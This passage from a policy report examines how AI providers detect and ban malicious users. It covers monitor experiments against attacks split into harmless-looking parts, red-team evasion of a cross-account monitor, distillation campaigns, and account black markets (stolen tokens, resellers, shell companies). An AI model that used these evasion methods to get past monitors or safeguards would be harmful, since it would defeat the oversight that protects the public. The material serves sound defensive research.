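The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also saw a modest shift from requests to build tools towards requests for work inside networks that the attackers had apparently already entered. This shift is evidence of a real change, although better detection could also have revealed more of the accounts making the second kind of request.

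Technical skill and the number of techniques used were only weak clues to risk. The correlation between risk and skill was 0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself. The correlation between risk and the number of techniques was 0.27. Each clue therefore accounts for only 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in risk. It also didn't matter whether people used the chatbot, the API or Claude Code, and 80 per cent had used Claude Code. Anthropic's September report similarly says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

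These comparisons are all between banned accounts. About 65 per cent of those accounts had sought help with hiding or scrambling files and code, but some honest companies also scramble their code to stop competitors from copying it. If 1 per cent of the honest customers in the earlier example did so, a rule against it would flag about 650 attackers and 100,000 honest customers. If only 0.001 per cent did, the rule would flag 100 honest customers, and 87 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. The study is compatible with either figure. To find out which is closer, Anthropic would have to run the same analysis on a random sample of accounts it had not banned.

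The sample also reflects what Anthropic's detection was good at finding. Few of the accounts had used Claude to move between machines inside a network, perhaps because attackers seldom ask for that or because those who do are mistaken for hired testers. Selection can also weaken correlations. If unskilled attackers who did little harm were never investigated, skill and risk could be closely related among attackers in general but only loosely related among the banned ones.

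### Experiments on monitors with memory

Researchers who stage an attack know which requests belong to it, so they can count both the attackers that a monitor misses and the legitimate users it flags. Several teams have used this approach to test whether monitors do better when they keep a record of past requests.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a set of dangerous questions that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models get wrong. They kept 50 biology questions from 4,800 candidates, along with some in cybersecurity. Their simulated attacker used a weak model to break each question into harmless-looking parts, then put those parts to a stronger model. GPT-5 gave the right answer to about 1 per cent of the biology questions when asked directly, while asking in parts yielded the right answer to about half.

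The researchers measured detection by how often a monitor scored a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. An existing safety classifier that judged one request at a time scored 0.60 on the divided questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. When the monitor kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests and judged them together, the trained classifier's score rose only to 0.79, but a larger general-purpose model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Memory seems to help most when the model is good at working out what the remembered requests have in common.

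A score of 0.86 is still far too low to justify automatic bans. On average, 14 per cent of honest users look more suspicious than an attacker, which would be 1.4 million accounts in the earlier example. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because the honest users in the test were asking about the same sensitive subjects as the attackers. But the monitor became less precise when attackers mixed in many innocent requests, and the test assumed that all of an attacker's requests came from one identifiable user.

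#### Memory across accounts

A later experiment dropped that assumption. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a system in which one model supervised an attack and gave small, ordinary-sounding jobs to stronger models working in separate accounts. A standard monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds. They also built their own monitor, which works in four steps.

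1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests.
4. When a request looks suspicious, or a group has collected enough evidence, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

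The last step takes a lot of computation but rarely runs, so about 99 per cent of traffic suffers almost no delay. The researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations from coding assistants and web chats. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8 per cent of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55 per cent at the same rate of mistakes. The new monitor did better when attacks were more common, catching between 81 and 87 per cent with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one.

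Six people with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months attacking it. They found ways to delay detection by disguising how the parts of an attack were related, and the researchers changed the design in response. During the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to trick a model tend to reuse variations of the same trick, even when they change accounts.

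Memory across accounts clearly helps. But at an error rate of 1.47 per cent, the monitor would misjudge 147,000 of 10 million honest customers if each had one conversation, and real attackers are probably much rarer than one in 100. The harmless traffic came mostly from software development and everyday browsing, and the test treated the exercises used in security contests as forbidden. The test therefore measured how well the monitor separates hacking from programming. Telling a thief from a hired security tester would be harder, because both hack.

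#### A more accurate monitor within one conversation

The strongest recent detection rate comes from a monitor with a shorter memory. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier at Reflection AI to read the internal calculations of the company's Beam model and update a running summary of the conversation. When set to flag no more than 5 per cent of a collection of difficult harmless sessions, it caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a separate model that read the text. Running the classifier on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by only 0.6 per cent.

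The 93.1 per cent also leaves out the hardest cases, because it covers only labelled passages. An AI judge labelled each passage as harmful or harmless by working through a set of policy questions, and left it unlabelled if the answers conflicted. A request that is harmful from a thief but harmless from a tester could well be left unlabelled.

#### Honest customers who act alike

Providers can often link the accounts in an illicit distillation campaign through payments and network addresses. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether a provider could find such accounts from their questions alone. He added 50 cooperating accounts to real, public chat records and had a monitor look for accounts whose topics shifted together.

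On 17 weeks of records held back for a final test, the monitors caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none. One version still caught 50 to 96 per cent when the campaigns mixed in ordinary questions.

But honest people also act together. Students ask about the same homework, and companies send similar requests from several accounts. When Khilar simulated a customer testing a model on a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm about 80 per cent of the time, as often as it did for distillation. It was detecting accounts that changed subject together, whether or not they were stealing. The 50 accounts also made up at least 14 per cent of those under observation, but they would be only 0.05 per cent of a service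 with 100,000 accounts. When the share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms low.

A campaign like Moonshot's, which forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, may be impossible to detect this way, since the requests come from ordinary users. Khilar's results are better when the provider has other evidence to start from. Given 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, his method found 96 to 100 per cent of all the campaign's accounts, although he had told it how large the campaign was and chosen the thresholds with hindsight. A second signal could help here too, since payment records might identify the first few accounts and the questions might lead to the rest.

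### Wrongful bans and appeals

The best public evidence of how often providers ban the wrong customers is Anthropic's count of bans and appeals. Experiments can't show how often this happens in practice. The figures below run from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
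|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5 per cent, but their appeals became three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have made mistakes more often as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient.

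The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4 per cent of the total, but the number of wrongful bans could be much higher. If users who did not appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, about 1.2 million of the bans would have been wrong. The real number is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some honest people will have gone to a competitor instead of appealing, and reviewers may have rejected appeals from some innocent users.

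Most of these bans probably have nothing to do with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or signing up from a country it doesn't serve. Such accounts are much more common than spies, so detectors for them should be right more often than the one in the earlier example. The error rate for all bans is therefore a poor guide to how often Anthropic wrongly bans a security researcher.

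One mistake can also affect many people. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at a company called Belo and later restored them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the only apparent explanation was a false alarm, probably from an automated system, and that the company had to appeal through an online form. Belo drew attention to its case by complaining on social media. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI services, argues that public pressure sometimes makes a company reconsider, which is little help to users without an audience.

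OpenAI is harder to assess because its *Trust & transparency* page has figures for government data requests and reports of child abuse material, but not for bans or successful appeals. OpenAI says it expects its cybersecurity checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic". Like Anthropic's overall rate for Fable 5, that estimate is for all traffic, so it is little help in judging how often the checks affect security researchers.

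### Evidence that would settle the question

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services to report some of the missing numbers, including how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. They must also publish measures of how accurate their automated moderation is (Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*). The European Commission put ChatGPT in the law's strictest category for search engines on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Services in that category must also have an external audit every year (KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*).

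These reports mostly don't cover the services attackers use. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search feature and several other services, but not the API. According to the letter, OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, so the total doesn't show the number of actual suspensions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of the Claude.ai website, but most of the 832 banned accounts had used Claude Code.

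Experience with social media suggests that reporting rules are not enough on their own. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports that eight large platforms filed on the EU's standard forms against 630 million records of individual decisions that the same platforms had sent to a public database. Every platform had problems with consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their database records.

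Appeals to an outside body could be more informative, but only if it can see the evidence. Platforms reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal appeals, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). That is about three times Anthropic's latest rate, though many of those disputes concerned single posts. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent reviewer, received more than 14,000 requests about account suspensions and accepted over 5,000, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could judge fewer than 150 because the platforms rarely sent the content, and it overturned 35 per cent of those. An AI provider might have less to send. After its usual 30-day retention period, Anthropic may still have the flagged messages, but it would no longer have the months of ordinary work that might explain them.

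An outside auditor could use a modest random sample to estimate what share of a provider's cybersecurity bans are wrong, without waiting for anyone to appeal. If it reviewed 1,000 bans and found 100 to be wrong, the true share would probably lie between 8 and 12 per cent. But the audit would not reveal the attackers the provider had missed, or the share of all honest customers who get banned.

To learn whether a provider can tell attackers from legitimate customers, someone would have to test its safeguards on a realistic mix of users. The closest precedent, reported by the Miami Herald, is the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation testing Anthropic's new classifier before Fable 5 returned. A fuller test would recruit hired testers with real contracts, ordinary developers, and specialists with permission to play the attackers. All of them would use the service through normal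 accounts for several weeks, without the provider knowing who was who.

The test would have to be large, because honest users rarely trigger a good detector. If a detector flags none of n honest accounts, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its false-flag rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is under 0.01 per cent would therefore take 30,000 honest accounts with no false flags. The accounts must also be independent. Khilar saw no false alarms in 960 trials, but the trials came from only 24 weeks of traffic, so he could conclude only that the weekly rate was below about 12 per cent.

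The testers would also have to decide how to count a ban on a hijacked account, because the ban stops an attacker but also cuts off an honest customer. A fair test would record both effects.

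## Do bans and identity checks stop abuse or move it?

Even a provider that could identify every attacker would not know what they do after a ban. They may give up, pay more to carry on, or carry on through another account, service or model. The provider's records look the same in all three cases, because the banned account stops sending requests. In the formula, d is 0 if every attacker gives up and 1 if they all carry on elsewhere as before. An attacker who has to pay more falls in between. If the price of an account rises from $1 to $2, for example, an attacker with $1,000 can buy half as many, so some of the abuse stops even though the attacker continues.

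The best measurements come from older services, where researchers could buy fake accounts and count malicious files.

### What phone checks did to the price of a Google account

Google asks many new users to enter a code sent to their phone, since phone numbers usually cost money, unlike made-up email addresses. *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues, 2014) is a ten-month study of how this affected people who create accounts in bulk. The researchers tracked 14 sellers' prices, bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined 300,000 more that Google had disabled for abuse.

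Phone verification made accounts much more expensive. A thousand Yahoo accounts cost about $8, while a thousand phone-verified Google accounts cost between $85 and $500. But the price of the Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 per cent during the study, because sellers had found a way to get free internet phone numbers in bulk. Between October and January, 60 to 80 per cent of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled had been verified with these numbers.

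In January Google blocked numbers from that source. It also limited other internet phone numbers, and those of some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to verifying one account each. Prices rose between 43 and 67 per cent from their low point, returning to their earlier level. When Thomas and colleagues bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12 per cent used the phone company that had previously supplied 80 per cent. Some of the others used internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before. Google had made accounts more expensive and pushed the sellers to other carriers, but it had not stopped them from selling accounts.

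Google could not refuse those carriers as well. At the worst internet phone company, 41 per cent of registrations were legitimate. At the next seven carriers, between 91 and 99 per cent were, so blocking them would have mostly affected honest people. Google instead limited how many accounts each number could create and, according to its *Verify your account*, still does.

Bans also raised the price of accounts that lasted. Google disabled 68 per cent of the first batch of purchased accounts within a month, so a buyer who wanted 1,000 accounts to last a month had to buy about 3,125. At $150 per thousand, that cost $469 instead of $150. A spammer who could finish the job in an afternoon still paid $150 per thousand.

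An attacker pays the price of the cheapest route still open. Suppose a fake sign-up costs $1, a stolen login $6 and a rented identity $50. If a new check raises the cost of a fake sign-up to $100, the attacker switches to stolen logins and pays $6. People selling Google accounts had gone from a very cheap source of phone numbers back to the next cheapest, so the price of an account returned to its earlier level.

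### Malware that left Google Drive

A provider can also make abuse harder without banning anyone, as Google did when it began warning people who opened suspicious files in Google Drive. The security company Netskope had ranked Drive as the most abused cloud storage service of 2021, with 37 per cent of the malicious downloads, according to Vumetric's *Google Drive accounted for the most malware downloads from cloud storage sites* (2022). By February 2022 Drive's share had fallen for five months in a row, while Microsoft OneDrive's had climbed to 45 per cent, its highest in a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Services Are Increasingly Exploited for Command and Control in Cyber Espionage* says Drive's decline was probably due to the warnings, but they were recent, so they may not explain how it began.

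The malware appears to have moved from Google to Microsoft, but OneDrive's share of malicious downloads could also have risen because there were fewer from Drive. Suppose that out of 1,000 malicious downloads, 370 came from Drive, 300 from OneDrive and 330 from other cloud services. If the warnings had stopped all but 40 of Drive's and nothing had moved, OneDrive would still have had 300, but out of 670, so its share would have risen from 30 to 45 per cent.

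Another of Netskope's figures counts against that reading. In February 2022 cloud services delivered 65 per cent of all malware downloads, about the same as their average for the year. If a third of the cloud downloads had disappeared, that share should have dropped to about 55 per cent, unless malware on ordinary websites declined at the same time. Most of the files that left Drive probably moved to another cloud service.

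OneDrive accounted for 30 per cent of cloud-delivered malware in 2022, and attackers also made heavy use of GitHub and the website builder Weebly, according to ITPro's *Cloud-delivered malware attacks almost tripled in 2022*. Netskope links the growth in malware to the growing number of cloud users. If Google Drive's share had halved while the total tripled, it would still have delivered 50 per cent more malicious files than before.

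### The price of a fake account in each country

Since December 2025, a public index has listed the price of getting a fake account past a phone check on more than 500 platforms and in every country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes the index, which collects prices from some of the largest sellers. The average prices below cover the year to July 2025. The last column multiplies them by 5,000, roughly the number of Claude accounts in Alibaba's first pool.

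| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Cost of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $24,650 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $16,200 |
| United States | $0.26 | $1,300 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $500 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $400 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. National rules can therefore make a fake account dozens of times more expensive, but only if it uses a number from that country. On WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the number, someone who wants to pass as a local has to pay the local price. On Facebook, a cheap foreign number works just as well. When Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries.

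AI services resemble Facebook here, because only the provider sees where a customer's phone number comes from. A provider could refuse numbers from the cheapest countries, but that would shut out honest customers there, and a well-funded attacker could still buy numbers from more expensive countries. Most of the 5,380 accounts through which Moonshot sent requests to Claude appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Even at the Japanese price, phone codes for all of them would have cost about $26,500, a small expense for a company that trains its own models.

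A rising price does not prove that enforcement works. In the index, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The platforms had not suddenly become stricter, so the price probably rose because more people wanted accounts.

### Chinese AI companies and Claude

The most complete record of what happens after an AI service bans users concerns illicit distillation. Since February 2026, Anthropic has identified campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese companies and given figures for five of them.

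| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380, in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273, in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

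Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning, the steps a model works through before it answers, and used it to train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account.

Anthropic doesn't say how long Alibaba took to move to its second pool after losing the first, so the amount of collection it missed is unknown. At the campaign's average of about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months, losing one day would have reduced what it collected by about 1 per cent, and losing a week by about 8 per cent. The second pool also served DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Alibaba was probably renting access from proxy networks that had many accounts ready.

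Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu (which trades outside China as Z.ai) wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of the leading American models. It tried Claude Fable first but eventually gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

The filter stopped Zhipu from getting what it wanted out of Fable, which is a success from Anthropic's side. But Zhipu then turned to another company's model, and to an older Anthropic model that it used mainly to grade the other model's answers. Whether the world was any safer depends on how good the other company's model was at hacking, and Anthropic doesn't name that model. If it was nearly as good as Fable, d was close to 1.

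Two more companies found ways around account bans. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't need accounts to collect them. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic thinks MiniMax did this to save customers' conversations for training.

Anthropic has also tried to make each exchange less useful to anyone copying its models. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't alter the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of tricking the model into revealing its full reasoning. Changes like these also apply to any new accounts a banned company opens and to conversations that resellers record, but they can't stop the company from switching to a rival's model.

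The closest example of abuse stopping altogether is Mythos, an invitation-only model against which Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts. Only about 200 firms have access, so Anthropic can look at each one. It could hardly do the same for the millions of people who use its other models. Even with these limits, the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

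### What a stolen AI account costs

The black-market price of an AI account has more than doubled this year, according to the September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's AI threat tracker. Prices should rise if bans and identity checks are making abuse harder. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, also reports strong demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor.

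Price alone can't separate stricter enforcement from higher demand, as the election figures showed, but the number of accounts sold can help. If enforcement were making accounts scarce, buyers should be paying more for fewer of them, whereas a rush of new buyers would raise both price and sales. Kasada (2026), a company that sells protection against bots, counted an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts sold each day in the first quarter on the criminal marketplaces it monitors, up from six a day three months earlier, while supply hardly changed. A 640-fold rise is so large that some of it may reflect which markets Kasada was monitoring, but it clearly suggests higher demand.

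Black-market access to AI models is also still very cheap. The Financial Times reported on 26 September that sellers were offering access to Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription sells for $6. Even if that price has doubled from $3 in the past year, it is still only 3 per cent of the official price.

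Some sellers replace banned accounts for free, so the seller pays for each ban first, and buyers pay only through the price. Suppose an account costs the seller $1 and lasts ten days on average before the provider bans it. A month of guaranteed access then takes three accounts and costs the seller $3. If the provider finds accounts in five days instead, it takes six accounts and costs $6. Faster bans therefore make abuse more expensive, but a provider would have to find accounts within hours to make access through this seller cost as much as a legitimate subscription.

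### Does a check tie an account to the person using it?

An identity check shows that a particular person was present when somebody opened or upgraded an account. Abuse happens later, and there are several ways someone else could be using the account by then.

The simplest way around an identity check is to buy an account that has already passed one. Account farms acquire accounts in bulk for developers in China, some of whom pay as little as a tenth of the usual price, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Parts of this trade exploit people who supply their biometric data, so the identity on an account may be real but belong to someone other than the customer. Fixed Intel, a threat-intelligence site, describes ready-made accounts sold on a Russian-speaking market, which let buyers skip both sign-up and customer checks. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android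 Phones Reveals Flaws in SMS* describes services that defeated text-message checks at scale using other people's infected phones.

An attacker can also take over a session that the owner has already started. When someone signs in, the service gives their browser a session token, a string that keeps them signed in. Malware that copies the token lets a thief carry on as that person without entering a password or a code. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the identity company Okta, is named after this technique. Okta also analysed stolen data that criminals had released on Telegram in August 2026. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that the data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI services, along with dozens of working API keys.

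A stolen API key also lets an attacker skip sign-up. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Stricter sign-up checks could give thieves more reason to steal real accounts, which would move the loss from the provider's free trials to its customers' bills. The provider's ban figures would not show this shift. Both fake accounts and account theft are growing, and nobody has measured how much of the theft comes from making fake accounts harder to open.

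A reseller can pass an identity check honestly and then let in anyone who pays. Kirk describes one called Poison Claude, which collected promotional credits from Amazon's cloud and used them to sell access to Claude. A set-up mistake revealed nearly 900 active users. Anthropic found another reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The operator signed in through the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so the earlier bans had evidently not stopped the network.

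#### What a hardware key can and cannot do

OpenAI requires individual security researchers to use a physical security key, which protects well against some of these routes but does nothing to stop others.

| What the attacker has | Does a hardware key stop it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's password or a texted code | Yes | |
| A copied session token | No, because the owner has already signed in | Tying the session to one device, or asking for the key again before sensitive work |
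| A stolen API key | No, because a program uses it without signing in | Accepting requests only from approved network addresses |
| An account whose owner sold it | Only slows it, since the seller can hand over the device or sign in for the buyer | Repeating the identity check at unpredictable times |
| A reseller's service | No, because the reseller signs in with its own device | Monitoring what the account does |

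A security key works best against thieves, because their victims don't want to let them in. It does much less when the account holder cooperates with the attacker. Repeating the identity check would expose a sold account if the seller had disappeared, but not if the seller was still available to pass it.

Kirk also recommends passkeys, credentials stored on a device in place of a password, as a defence against mass sign-ups. Okta has yet to see one in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That is mildly encouraging, but Okta sells sign-in products, and fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while so many services accept an email address. In one month they tried to register with an AI video company more than 105,000 times from 251 network addresses. If the company required passkeys, they would probably look for a service with weaker sign-up checks before buying that many devices.

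### Would casual abusers drop out?

Supporters of bans and checks can accept most of this and still think the effort worthwhile. Alibaba can afford another 5,000 accounts, but a teenager who wants help breaking into a school's network may not have $6 in cryptocurrency or know which seller to trust. A check that only slightly hinders determined attackers still reduces abuse if it deters the rest.

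How much it helps to drive away amateurs depends on how much of the damage they do. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model. Nine hundred are amateurs who do $500 of damage each, 90 are professional criminals who do $50,000 each, and ten are state hackers who do $5 million each. A check that drives away every amateur cuts the number of abusers by 90 per cent but the damage by less than 1 per cent. If the model lets each amateur do as much damage as a professional, the same check cuts the damage by about 45 per cent. The case for such checks therefore grows stronger as models get better at guiding beginners through attacks.

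It also assumes that amateurs give up when access gets harder. Some evidence suggests that they look for cheaper access first. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes criminals with few resources turning to shared accounts and brokered API keys, and two new sellers who quickly attracted interest. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that buyers on these markets mostly want low prices, access from a blocked country and some anonymity. Higher prices should deter buyers looking for a bargain, but not someone like the French-speaking activist, who used only stolen keys.

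I expect some casual abusers to drop out, because many people give up on anything that takes an evening to set up. No published figures show how many do, and providers' counts of banned accounts don't measure this, because one person may hold a hundred accounts.

### How to measure what moved

To estimate d, the share of blocked abuse that moves to other services, several providers would have to pool their numbers. Suppose one provider introduces an identity check and its abuse cases fall from 1,000 a month to 400. Over the same period its rivals' cases rise from 2,000 to 2,500, and their usual growth would explain 100 of the extra 500. Then 400 of the 600 cases have moved to rivals, and d is about two-thirds. The first provider would report a 60 per cent fall, but abuse across the industry would be only about 6 per cent lower than without the check. A provider could introduce the check in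 a few countries at a time, which would make it less likely that a change in the rest of the market was a coincidence.

Investigators could test the claim that bans stop casual abusers by counting people as well as cases. Those who recognise an operator's methods, as Anthropic did with the producer of fake news in Bangladesh, could record how many of the operators they ban return within three months, and how much money and skill those operators have. The claim would be supported if amateurs rarely returned and professionals usually did.

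The method that Thomas and colleagues used on Google accounts would also work here. For $6,000 a month, a provider could buy 1,000 accounts at $6 each and record the price, how many worked and how many days each one lasted. It could then calculate the real cost of a day's access. It could also trace where the sellers got the accounts. Britain offers a test from outside the industry. In April 2025 it became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards behind many fake accounts, and the Cambridge researchers say their index can track the law's effects. If the price of British numbers rose while stocks of foreign numbers grew, that would mean the trade had moved abroad.

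All these counts would miss attackers who leave commercial services for an open-weight model, which ReliaQuest says some criminals are doing. Any estimate of d from the providers' records would therefore be too low. Investigators who clean up after intrusions are best placed to correct it, because they sometimes recover the attackers' tools, as Microsoft's did with SesameOp. If they routinely recorded which model those tools called and whose account paid for it, a provider could learn where the people it banned had gone.
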